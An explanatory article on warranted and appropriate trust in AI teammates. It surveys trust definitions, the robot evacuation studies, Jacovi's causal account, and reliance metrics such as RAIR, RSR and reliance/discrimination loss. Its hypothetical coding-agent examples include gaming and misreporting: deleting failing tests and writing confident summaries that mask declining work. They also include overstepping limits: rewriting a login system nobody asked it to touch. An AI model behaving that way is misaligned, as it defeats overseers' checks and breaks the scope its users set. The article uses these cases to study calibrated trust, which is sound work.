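# Warranted trust between people and AI teammates, and the shared beliefs that support it

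## What is trust in an AI teammate, and how can there be too much or too little of it?

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and one AI agent who depend on each other's work to reach a common goal. An AI agent here means software or a robot that acts on its own rather than only responding when asked. A pilot and an uncrewed aircraft flying alongside can form such a team, as can a programmer and a coding agent who share a codebase. The person can rarely check everything the AI does, so the work goes ahead only if the person trusts the AI to some degree. Researchers studied this kind of trust long before today's AI, first between colleagues in organisations and then between operators and automation such as autopilots and factory controllers. They found that some people trust too much and leave work to a machine that cannot do it, while others trust too little and reject a machine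 that can.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the first, even if the first cannot monitor or control the other. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so cooperation is not always evidence of trust. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague she does not trust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, so she runs no risk. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but no sensible subordinate will risk bringing him any.

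*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applied the idea to machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Lee and See preferred "attitude" to "willingness" because, in the psychological theory they borrow, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and a person's confidence in their own skill also affect what the person does, so defining trust as an intention or a behaviour would mix the effects of trust with the effects of these other factors. For most purposes the two definitions can be combined, so that trust is an attitude of expecting another party to do its part, joined with a willingness to be exposed to harm if it does not. Mayer and his co-authors had in mind a party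 that people perceive as acting with volition, and it remains in dispute whether people can trust an AI in this sense or only rely on it.

Take a developer who asks a coding agent to rewrite the part of a shop's website that handles refunds. Her trust is her expectation that the new code will work, along with her readiness to answer for it if customers get the wrong money back. The agent's trustworthiness is a fact about the agent and not about her: how far it will in fact do what she trusts it to do. Reliance is what she does, in this case merging the code without reading every line. (Handing over the job in the first place, which researchers call delegation, is also a form of reliance.)

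How much a programmer relies on an AI agent can easily differ from how much she trusts it. With a deadline an hour away, she may merge the agent's code despite having doubts about it. On a quiet day, she may fix a one-line bug by hand even though she fully trusts the agent with it, because writing the request would take longer. If she is working on a throwaway copy, accepting the agent's changes doesn't show whether she trusts it, since she has nothing to lose.

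How closely people's reliance on a robot matches their trust in it depends on the setting. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) let people choose whether a robot should guide them through a simulated maze under time pressure, and asked whether they had trusted it. Choice and stated trust had a correlation of 0.745, where 1 would be a perfect match. The gap can be much wider. In his slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, Wagner recounts an experiment by Booth and colleagues on whether students would open a secure door for a robot. Fifteen students said afterwards that they had considered it might carry a bomb, but 13 of them had let it in anyway. A measure that treated opening the door as a sign of trust would have counted all 13 as trusting the robot. The National Academies' *Human-AI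 Teaming* (2022), a review by an American expert committee, notes that many studies concerned with system performance define trust as reliance or compliance.

### Too much trust and too little

Overtrust is trust above what the other party's trustworthiness supports, and undertrust is trust below it. Overtrust leads to what automation researchers usually call misuse, which is relying on a machine when one should not. Undertrust leads to disuse, which is rejecting a machine that would have helped. Lee and See describe real cases of both. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which reduced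 the benefits the machines might have brought.

Cases like these show what people did, but we can only infer their attitude. The crew of a drifting ship may trust the navigation system too much, or they may be busy and not think about it. A warning about failure rates might help an overtrusting crew but would do little for an overworked one.

People can undertrust an AI teammate without being hostile to it. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but the National Academies committee points to evidence that distrust is a separate attitude and not just the low end of the trust scale. A developer may undertrust a coding agent merely because the last one she tried was weaker. She may also trust the same agent too little on one task and too much on another. For example, she may read every line of the routine tests, which the agent writes well, but approve its changes to the login system, where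 it makes mistakes, without checking them. Her trust would look about right if it were averaged over the two tasks.

### The evacuation experiment

Operators' trust tends to build up over a run of good performance and fall sharply after a failure, according to research summarised in *Deep Learning, Transparency and Trust in Human Robot Teamwork* (Lewis, Li and Sycara, 2020). In one experiment on overtrust, the researchers were surprised to find no such drop.

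Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, paid volunteers at Georgia Tech, most of them students, $10 each and did not tell them that an emergency was coming. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which took an efficient route for 13 of the 26 people in the main experiment and a roundabout one for the other 13. According to Georgia Tech's account of the study, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot giving bad guidance went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice before it found the right one. After the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke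 and the robot, now brightly lit with red LEDs, its white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The participant had entered the building through a different doorway, which had exit signs over it.

All 26 participants followed the robot. The team then tested 16 more people with robots that performed worse. In some runs, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In others, with six participants, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture during the emergency. Even then, most did not leave the way they had come in. Of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three used the marked exit, Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016).

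In the main experiment, people obeyed a bad robot guide as much as a good one, which suggests overtrust. The robot's advice was not plainly wrong, since it pointed to a real exit. But trust that would have been the same whatever the robot had done is not warranted, even when the robot happens to be right.

It is much less clear why people followed the robot. The researchers suspected that it had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. Wagner, a co-author, later wrote in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that people in emergencies tend to be tense and confused and to react to a robot without considering its performance. According to his slides, participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, and few noticed the exit sign because they were focused on the robot. Both facts weaken the result somewhat. A person who doesn't believe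 in the fire has little at stake, so following the robot is hardly trust in Mayer's sense. But participants did say that they trusted it.

In the earlier maze experiments, by contrast, 53 percent of people reported less trust after the robot had guided them badly, and 50 percent did so in a simulated emergency. So it would be rash to assume that the evacuation result applies to calm desk work, where a developer has time to remember that the agent broke the build yesterday. In evacuations, though, people have remained willing to follow robots. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) describes a surprise smoke alarm with 112 people, in which a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit and 95.28 percent followed it. That figure measures reliance, which would be overtrust only if the robot were a poor guide.

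### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information on which trust can rest into three kinds: performance (how well the machine does its job), process (how it does it) and purpose (what it is for). In the main evacuation experiment, half the participants had seen the robot perform badly, and nobody had told them how it chose its routes, but a label on its side stated its purpose. They may have trusted it because of its purpose alone. That would fit Wagner's remark, in Georgia Tech's account, that people think such systems "know more about the world than they really do". This is only one interpretation, since the main comparison varied the robot's performance and not its label.

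For the developer, performance is the share of the agent's past changes that worked. Process is how the agent does the work, such as whether it reads the surrounding code first and whether it makes a failing test pass by fixing the fault or by deleting the test. Purpose is what its makers built it to do. An agent built to finish coding tasks may write excellent code for a refund policy that the shop should never have adopted, and its coding record gives her no reason to trust it on the policy.

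A machine's good record can mislead even within the job it was built for. Lewis and colleagues retell the case of an image classifier whose training pictures showed wolves only against snow. Given a picture of a wolf without snow, it labelled the animal a dog. Someone who had seen only its results on snowy pictures would have trusted it highly, and with good evidence. Knowing that it relied on the background would have shown them that they shouldn't trust it to recognize wolves without snow.

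Lewis and colleagues write that human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, has nonetheless paid more attention to performance than to process and purpose, and has mostly assumed that purpose is evident. That assumption was reasonable for pre-programmed automation, whose designers fixed its purpose in advance. But a system that learns and adapts may come to pursue something different over time, so someone who judged its purpose only at the start may be trusting it because of a purpose it no longer has.

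### When an AI is a teammate and not a tool

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare two machines on which a pilot's life might depend: an autopilot and an autonomous drone that replaces a trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. The pilot sets the autopilot's heading and altitude much as one picks a floor in an elevator. They expect that the same pilot would recoil from relying on the drone. The autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily verify, whereas relying on the drone requires the pilot to give up control in the belief that it will help when needed.

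Part of the difference is autonomy, because the drone has to choose its actions in situations nobody specified beforehand. It also matters that pilot and drone depend on each other and work towards a common goal. A friendly manner matters less than one might think. Lyons and colleagues mention Paro, a robotic baby seal that draws warm social responses but has no autonomy, and an automated warehouse cart that plans its own work but has no apparent social relationship with anyone. Neither is much of a teammate. In the developer's office, a program that tidies the layout of her code is a tool. The agent that writes refund functions while she reorganises the database those functions read from is closer to a teammate, because she and the agent can each break the other's work.

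Researchers disagree about when to call a machine a teammate. Lyons and colleagues argue that because machines are deterministic and algorithmic, the line between automation and autonomy depends on the observer, and they count this distinction among the field's key debates. On this view, whether something is a teammate depends partly on how the person sees it. A rival definition, which they also quote, requires the machine to carry out both the task work and the teamwork of a human teammate. The National Academies committee notes that most research on trust in teams assumes a shared goal, and it thinks that assumption needs examining because goals can diverge when conditions change fast. An AI may also act on wider information than its human partner has, and lose the partner's trust without having performed badly. Defining a human-AI team by mutual dependence and a common goal avoids the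 dispute over what the machine is, because one can check the dependence by looking at how the work is arranged. This definition doesn't resolve the committee's concern, since someone still has to find out whether the goal is shared.

This distinction means that a teammate needs to know more than a tool user does. Someone using a tool can usually judge each output as it arrives, and most of what she needs to know is how reliable the tool has been. Teammates act at the same time, and each has to plan around what the other will do next. A person may decide to rely on an agent because of its purpose or its reliability, as Lewis and colleagues put it, but teamwork depends on being able to predict the agent's behaviour, which requires knowledge of its process. Knowing that an agent's code is right nine times in ten helps a developer decide how carefully to review it, but doesn't help her foresee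 that the agent will rename a database column this afternoon while she is using it.

Some evidence suggests that being able to predict a machine's behavior helps people in ways that a reliability score cannot. When people know of a machine's faults in advance, the faults do not necessarily lower their trust, possibly because knowing how it may fail leaves them less uncertain. In an experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite, a planning system proposed new routes for an uncrewed aircraft. When it showed people the reason for a change, they complied twice as often, and how much they trusted the system no longer predicted whether they complied. Apparently they needed trust less when they could see the reason. Prediction still does not replace trust, as the boss who punishes messengers shows. If the developer knows that the agent deletes every test that fails, she can predict what it will do,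 but she will lock the test folder because she does not trust the agent with it.

The agent also has to anticipate the developer's changes, so Lyons and colleagues list shared mental models, meaning compatible understandings of the task and of each other, among the things such teams require. These understandings can be compatible but wrong. For example, the developer and the agent may both assume that nothing else reads the renamed column, coordinate the change smoothly, and break the accounts department's monthly report.

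## When is trust warranted and not merely accurate?

A person's trust in a teammate can be accurate by luck. Suppose a developer expects her coding agent to succeed nine times in ten because its website looks professional, and the agent does succeed that often. Her expectation is accurate, but she would have expected the same of a much worse agent with an equally professional website. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) proposes a definition of warranted trust that excludes such cases.

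### Vulnerability, anticipation and contracts

Jacovi and colleagues base their definition of trust on vulnerability, as Mayer does, but add that the person must be aware of the risk. A loan officer who uses an AI's credit scores risks lending to someone who defaults. If she believed the scores could never be wrong, she might use them, but she would not be trusting them. Jacovi and colleagues argue that because trust requires risk, an experiment that only asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

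On this account, the purpose of trust is to anticipate what the other party will do, and people accept such risks in the hope of doing so. Trust can fail to serve this purpose, since someone may trust a model completely and still be unable to predict how it will behave.

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means trusting that one can tell the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong, rather than trusting its overall performance. Suppose the loan officer's model sorts applicants into good and bad risks and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. With only that figure, she seems to have no reason to trust it. Then an explanation of the model shows her that, to use invented numbers, it is right for 90 percent of salaried applicants and 10 percent of self-employed ones, and the two groups are the same size. The model's average accuracy has not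 changed, but the officer can now follow it for salaried applicants.

Jacovi and colleagues use the word "contract" for the behaviour that a person trusts an AI to deliver. The term comes from philosophers' accounts of trust as confidence in a commitment. A contract may be explicit or merely assumed. It holds in a particular context, since a medical classifier can do well on patients like those in its training data and badly on others. It need not concern accuracy, since a person can also trust a model to keep data private or not to discriminate by race. Jacovi and colleagues hold that all trust in AI is trust in some contract, and that anyone who discusses it should say which. They quote Robert Hoffman, a researcher on trust in machines, who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally sure that it will crash on long ones. A single score for how much he trusts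 it would miss both facts. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) instead describes a system by its "trustworthiness profile", which is the set of all the contracts it ought to keep.

A contract also limits what the trusted party may do. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. Even if she means well, she has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents did not entrust her with decorating. A coding agent breaks its contract in the same way if it rewrites the login system when the developer asked it to fix refunds, even if the new login system is better.

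### The causal condition

Jacovi and colleagues call an AI trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A person trusts the AI to keep the contract if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Her trust is warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes that trust. More precisely, it must be possible, at least in theory, to change her trust by changing the AI's ability to keep the contract.

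Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model with an attractive interface. A company with a large budget can pay for both a good interface and a good model, so the two often go together, and a person who trusts a model for its interface will often be right. But if engineers quietly made the model worse and left the interface alone, she would trust it as much as before. Jacovi and colleagues also cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. This kind of trust does not lead to disappointment as long as the model is good, but Jacovi and colleagues still want developers to avoid it, because whatever sustains it may be missing in the next situation.

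Sociologists usually consider trust between people justified if the trusted person did not betray it. Jacovi and colleagues note that this definition exists because human failures are hard to interpret. Someone who is able and willing to keep a promise may still fail because she caught a cold. Jacovi and colleagues think AI does not present this difficulty, since it has no real intentions and its capabilities are well defined. That is truer of a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input than of an agent whose success varies from one task to the next. An agent's capability is better understood as a probability of keeping the contract, so a single success or failure does not establish whether the trust was warranted.

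### Reasoning and behaviour as sources of trust

An AI's trustworthiness can affect a person's trust only through something she can observe. Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when it comes from the AI's reasoning and extrinsic when it comes from the AI's behaviour.

A patient has something like intrinsic trust in a doctor who backs up a diagnosis with respected studies. With an AI, it requires that the person understand how the model really reaches its decisions, and that this process match her prior idea of good reasoning. Understanding alone is not enough. A layperson may be able to follow every branch of a small decision tree for a medical diagnosis, but if she has no idea what a sound diagnosis should depend on, seeing the branches gives her no grounds for trust. The prior can be quite modest, such as the conviction that the number of commas in a text should not affect the result.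 A developer has grounds for intrinsic trust if she can see that her agent looks up everything that calls the refund function before changing it, and knows that careful programmers do the same. (Whether the explanations that AI systems offer actually give people this kind of understanding is a question for experiments.)

Patients may also trust a doctor because of a long record of correct diagnoses, or a degree from a school known for strict examinations. This is extrinsic trust, and for AI it means trust in an evaluation. Such trust is warranted only if the AI must be able to keep the contract in order to pass the evaluation. This assumes that the cases are correctly labelled and representative, that conditions have not changed much since the cases were collected, and that the score measures what the contract is about. The last assumption often fails for fairness, because none of its several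 formal measures covers everything that people mean by the word.

Records from real use are the most realistic evidence, but nobody controls which cases turn up in them. Test sets give an evaluator more control, so they can be used to check one contract at a time, for example by comparing a model's performance on people of different races. However, the cases in a test set tend to differ from those in real use. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them would have passed any test made up of similar pictures. A score of 90 percent on small fixes to well-kept public software supports trusting an agent with similar work, but it supports much less trust if the shop's refund code is fifteen years old and undocumented. People who cannot run an evaluation themselves may rely on an expert's opinion, but then they have to decide which expert to trust.

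### Warranted distrust

In this framework, a person distrusts an AI if she believes it cannot keep a contract and therefore refuses to be vulnerable to the AI. Her distrust is warranted if the AI's inability to keep the contract causes it. Jacovi and colleagues think developers should want warranted distrust, because building an AI that keeps every relevant contract may be too difficult, and people can still make good use of a flawed one if they know which contracts it breaks. For example, a programmer can be right to merge an agent's routine tests without reading them and also right to keep the agent away from the login system.

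*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) gives different grounds for warranted distrust. Users may reasonably refuse to defer to an AI that has not demonstrated its reliability, for example because its training data is opaque or its record is poor. The two accounts agree when a poor record results from poor ability, as it usually does. They can disagree about an excellent new AI that has no record. Refusing to defer to it is reasonable given what the user knows, but the refusal is not caused by a lack of ability in the AI. If the refusal amounts to distrust, the causal definition makes it unwarranted.

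The difficulty mostly disappears if withholding trust does not have to mean distrusting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, most philosophers accept that a person can neither trust nor distrust someone. For example, a developer who has no evidence about a new agent has reason to withhold trust and try it on small jobs, but no reason yet to believe that it will fail.

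### Accurate trust that is not warranted

Much research on trust in AI uses a standard that does not mention causes. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, examined 65 studies published between 2012 and mid-2022 and found that researchers used terms such as "appropriate", "calibrated" and "warranted" trust in overlapping ways. One of the definitions they collected even describes warranted trust as a match between a system's actual capabilities and those the user perceives. To bring some order into this, they define trust as appropriate if and only if

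T(human, agent) = TW(agent),

where T is the person's belief about how trustworthy the agent is and TW is how trustworthy it actually is. Calibrated trust, in their usage, is the same match reached by correcting overtrust and undertrust over repeated interactions.

They add that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. In their example, a shopping website's polished design leads a visitor to trust its content, although she has no real evidence about the quality of the products. Her trust is appropriate only if the products happen to be about as good as she expects.

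Two developers at the shop, Ruth and Daniel, use the same coding agent. The contract is that a change works once it goes live. Both expect the agent to keep this contract 90 percent of the time, and it does. Ruth bases her estimate on a running count of how many of the last 20 changes worked. Daniel bases his on the fluent, confident summaries the agent writes of its own work. Then the agent's maker releases an update that cuts its success rate to 60 percent but leaves the summaries as fluent as before.

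After 20 more changes, Ruth has counted about 12 successes, where she had come to expect 18. An agent that was still right 90 percent of the time would do that badly only about once in 2,400 such stretches, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. She lowers her expectation to about 60 percent and starts reading the code before she merges it. Daniel still expects 90 percent, so he is prepared for 10 failures in his next 100 changes when there will be about 40.

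Before the update, Ruth and Daniel would have answered a questionnaire about their trust the same way. Both had appropriate trust, but only Ruth's was warranted, because only hers depended on how well the agent did its job. Daniel was like the people in the evacuation experiment who followed a bad guide as readily as a good one, except that his agent had so far performed well. But for the first few changes after the update, Ruth also expects 90 percent and is wrong, so her trust is briefly warranted without being appropriate.

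### How trust must change

Ruth's trust fell when the agent got worse, and by about the right amount. The causal definition requires only that trust change, not that it change in the right direction or by the right amount. The table adds three invented users to show what else this definition allows.

| How the user forms an expectation | Before the update (true rate 90%) | After the update (true rate 60%) | Warranted under the causal definition? |
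|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the last 20 changes (Ruth) | 90% | 60% | Yes |
| Goes by the agent's fluent summaries (Daniel) | 90% | 90% | No |
| Averages the agent's whole record, 200 old changes and 20 new ones | 90% | 87% | Yes |
| Gives up on any agent after a few failures in a row | 90% | 10% | Yes |
| Takes long explanations as a sign of care, when the agent writes longer ones the more it struggles | 90% | 95% | Yes |

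The last user trusts the agent more because it has become worse. Jacovi and colleagues probably did not mean to count this as warranted trust, since it would be odd to say that trustworthiness causes it, but it meets their stated condition. Their proposed test has a similar problem. They would measure a person's trust before and after changing the model's real trustworthiness, and take the size of the change in trust as the level of warranted trust. By that measure, the user whose trust drops from 90 to 10 percent scores higher than Ruth, whose trust drops to the correct figure.

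The words "at least in theory" are also a problem, because if one imaginable change is enough, nearly all trust counts as warranted. Daniel ignores a fall to 60 percent, but he would surely notice if the agent erased the shop's entire codebase, so his trust would count too.

Let w be the true probability that the agent keeps the contract, and let t(w) be the probability the user would come to expect if the true probability were w. Trust is appropriate if t(w) = w at the actual value of w. Under the causal definition, trust is warranted if t(w) varies with w. Neither condition is enough for a developer, who needs t(w) to stay close to w across all plausible values of w once she has had time to see the evidence. Mehrotra and colleagues make part of this point when they observe that if a person's trust is low for a nearly perfect system and only slightly higher for a perfect one, it is still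 inappropriate, even though it moved in the right direction.

Accounts of justified belief fill part of the gap. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, takes a reliabilist approach, on which a person's degree of confidence in an AI's trustworthiness is justified if it comes from an assessment process that tends to be accurate. This covers both direction and amount, since a process that yields 10 or 95 percent when the truth is 60 is not reliable. But the causal condition is still needed. Suppose that Daniel looked up each agent's score in a careful published test. This method is reliable because it would give him accurate expectations across many agents. But if the publisher tested this agent only once, before the update, he would still read 90 percent afterward, so the method also has to keep responding to the agent as it is now.

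Philosophers disagree about whether people must also know their reasons for trusting. Internalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, hold that the reasons must be available to the person who trusts, while externalists require only that a reliable process produced the trust. One objection to internalism is that such reasons are often too numerous and subtle to list. Externalism faces the objection that someone who takes a serious risk ought to be able to defend the decision. The causal definition is closer to externalism, and rightly allows that an experienced developer may sense that an agent's code has become worse before she can say why. But if she cannot name her evidence, she will not notice when it no longer applies, for example when she moves the agent from small fixes to a large redesign. She should therefore be able to say what her trust is based on when failure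 would cause serious harm.

In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed, so the practical aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to the untrustworthy. Evidence of who is trustworthy is hard to get because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. Other people's trust is no substitute, since even 50,000 people who buy the same biscuit can be wrong. O'Neill says people need evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation that they can judge, and she complains that many systems of accountability do not provide it. One of her examples is the consent form that patients sign without understanding it. Similarly, a developer would gain little from a long technical report on her agent that only its makers could follow. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative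 AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) likewise makes warranted reliance depend partly on whether the system communicates the limits of its competence and lets users inspect and contest its output.

O'Neill also writes, in a passage that Mehrotra and colleagues quote, that well-placed trust comes only from people who understand what is proposed and can refuse it. By this standard, a developer whose manager orders her to merge whatever the agent writes is not placing trust well, however good the agent is, and may only be relying on the agent.

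Baier suggests that a trust relationship is morally decent if it could survive each party's learning what the other relies on to keep it going. Relationships that depend on threats or on hidden breaches of trust fail this test. She was writing about people, and it is doubtful that an agent learns anything about Daniel in the relevant sense, but people can still apply the test to their own trust. If Daniel found out that his 90 percent came from fluent summaries, he would have reason to give it up. Ruth can find out that hers comes from a count of working changes and keep it. But her trust could still fail Baier's test if she counted a change as working whenever it passed its tests, and the agent deleted the tests that failed. Her trust would then depend on concealment without her knowing it.

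### Trusting while keeping count

Constant checking may seem to conflict with trust. Baier calls trust a "fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. She thinks it may be wiser to apply her test only where some distrust already exists, although she admits this is a risky bet. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) draws on an account of trust as "anti-monitoring", which connects trusting an AI with not having to watch it. On that account, Ruth, who never stops counting, may not trust the agent at all.

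According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beyond some threshold, the more a person monitors and constrains someone, the less she trusts them. Before the update, Ruth merged the agent's changes without reading them and found out afterwards whether they worked. She was exposed to every failure, and her count only affected how much she would risk the next time. After the update, she reads each change before merging it. To the extent that her reading catches the agent's mistakes, she is no longer vulnerable to them, and she relies on the agent to write the code without trusting it to be right.

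## How can one measure whether trust is appropriate?

Checking whether trust is appropriate takes information about both the person and the AI, but many common measures cover only the person.

### Questionnaires

The simplest way to find out how much people trust an AI is to ask them. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) studies the Human-Computer Trust Scale. People rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with nine statements about the system's competence, its benevolence (whether it acts in the user's interest), the risks of using it, and the legal or technical safeguards around it. The trust score is the mean of their ratings.

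A score of 3.8 on a trust scale is hard to interpret by itself. Beltrão and colleagues therefore had 938 people also describe their trust in words, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely", and used the answers to propose cut-offs. They suggest that moderate to high trust is desirable and that the top of the scale may indicate overtrust. But the participants had only watched short videos about facial recognition for policing or for payments, and nobody measured how well either system worked. The appropriate level of trust depends on how well a system works, so the cut-offs alone cannot show whether someone trusts it too much or too little.

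An average trust score can also combine beliefs that affect behaviour differently. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision, discussed it with an AI and could then change it. Between 38 and 44 percent changed from approval to rejection, whichever version of the AI they talked to. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance. An AI that seemed kinder but no more competent might therefore get a higher average trust score without people relying on it more.

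### Two ratios for reliance

Researchers can watch what people do with an AI's advice. Usually a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this procedure. Eight studies reported how often people's answers agreed with the AI's, and eight reported how often people switched after seeing the advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right.

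Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that do. They call them relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = (person wrong at first, AI right, person switches) / (person wrong at first, AI right)

RSR = (person right at first, AI wrong, person holds firm) / (person right at first, AI wrong)

Suppose Ruth, the developer who kept count of her agent's successes, judges whether each of 100 code changes is safe to merge, and then sees an AI reviewer's verdict. In 40 cases she is wrong and the AI is right, and she switches to the AI's answer in 28 of them, so her RAIR is 28/40 = 0.70. In 20 cases she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 14 of them, so her RSR is 14/20 = 0.70. In the other 40 cases she and the AI agree, both rightly in 30 and both wrongly in 10, and she keeps her answer.

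Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first answer already matches the AI's advice, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on their own judgment. About half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use an older approach that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. The AI reviewer is wrong 30 times, and Ruth ends up with the same wrong answer in 16 of those cases, so the older approach gives her an over-reliance rate of 53 percent. But in 10 of the 16 she had made the mistake before she saw any advice. Without those 10 cases, she gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 6 of 20 cases, or 30 percent.

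Her final verdict matches the AI's in 74 of the 100 cases. She agreed with it from the start in 40, rightly switched to its verdict in 28 and wrongly switched in 6. Daniel, who trusts fluent summaries, gives the same first answers as Ruth and also agrees with the AI in the end 74 times. But he switches in only 20 of the 40 cases where he should, and in 14 of the 20 where he should not. The table compares them with a colleague who starts from the same answers and always adopts the AI's verdict.

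| | Ruth | Daniel | Always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| RAIR | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| RSR | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 56% | 70% |

The rate of agreement with the AI does not distinguish Ruth from Daniel, nor does it show that both accept some wrong advice and reject some correct advice. Accuracy, which 16 of the 22 studies report, does distinguish them, but Ruth's accuracy is only slightly different from that of the colleague who copies everything.

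Combining the two ratios into one figure would bring back some of the same problems. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR compared with conditions without them, so the two effects would partly cancel in an average. If an AI is usually right, people can also raise an overall score just by following it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but there was no evidence that people had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

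Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 199 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw the AI's verdict, and about half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. The highlighting raised RAIR from 29.59 to 38.87 percent, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. RSR was 71.87 percent without highlighting and 69.45 percent with it, not a significant change. People mostly kept their own answers even when they were wrong, although on their own they were little more accurate than chance.

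The procedure may itself have made participants stubborn, since Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have to answer first may become attached to their answer. The method also needs a known right answer, which many decisions lack, and a first answer from the person, which isn't always available. For example, a developer who has an agent rewrite all the refund code never writes her own version to compare. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that researchers could use data on how others did the same tasks without AI to predict what people would have answered, but this would only approximate their answers.

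### Relying the wrong amount, or in the wrong cases

The two ratios measure each decision by its outcome. Suppose the AI reviewer is right about a certain kind of change 95 percent of the time, and Ruth is right 60 percent of the time. It would be sensible for her to follow the AI whenever they disagree, but she would sometimes give up a right answer for a wrong one, which would lower her RSR.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that judging reliance by outcomes leads to contradictions. A team that does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone seems to rely on the AI too little. But when researchers count errors case by case, they often find that people lose most by accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying too much.

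Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. For Ruth this is 34/60, or 0.57. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and always picks the better bet. The ideal decision-maker's reliance level is the appropriate one. Four scores then separate the two ways of going wrong:

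- R is the ideal decision-maker's expected score.
- R₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- Rₘ is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- B is the real person's score.

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss is the drop in performance from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss is the drop from following it in the wrong cases.

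Suppose an ideal reviewer could always tell from the code which of two conflicting verdicts was right. This reviewer would follow the AI in 40 of the 60 disagreements and score 90, missing only the 10 cases in which both verdicts are wrong. Always following the AI scores 70. An ideal reviewer who could follow the AI only 34 times, as Ruth did, would miss six more cases and score 84. Ruth scored 72, so her reliance loss is (90 − 84)/20 = 0.30 and her discrimination loss is (84 − 72)/20 = 0.60. She relies on the AI slightly too little overall, even though she accepted bad advice six times, and she loses twice as much by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. Daniel's reliance loss is also 0.30, but his discrimination loss is 1.40. The colleague who always follows the AI has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss.

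The assumption about the ideal reviewer gives her the benefit of hindsight. In real experiments, nobody knows exactly how much the available information reveals. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound for R by treating the experimental data as the full truth, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases.

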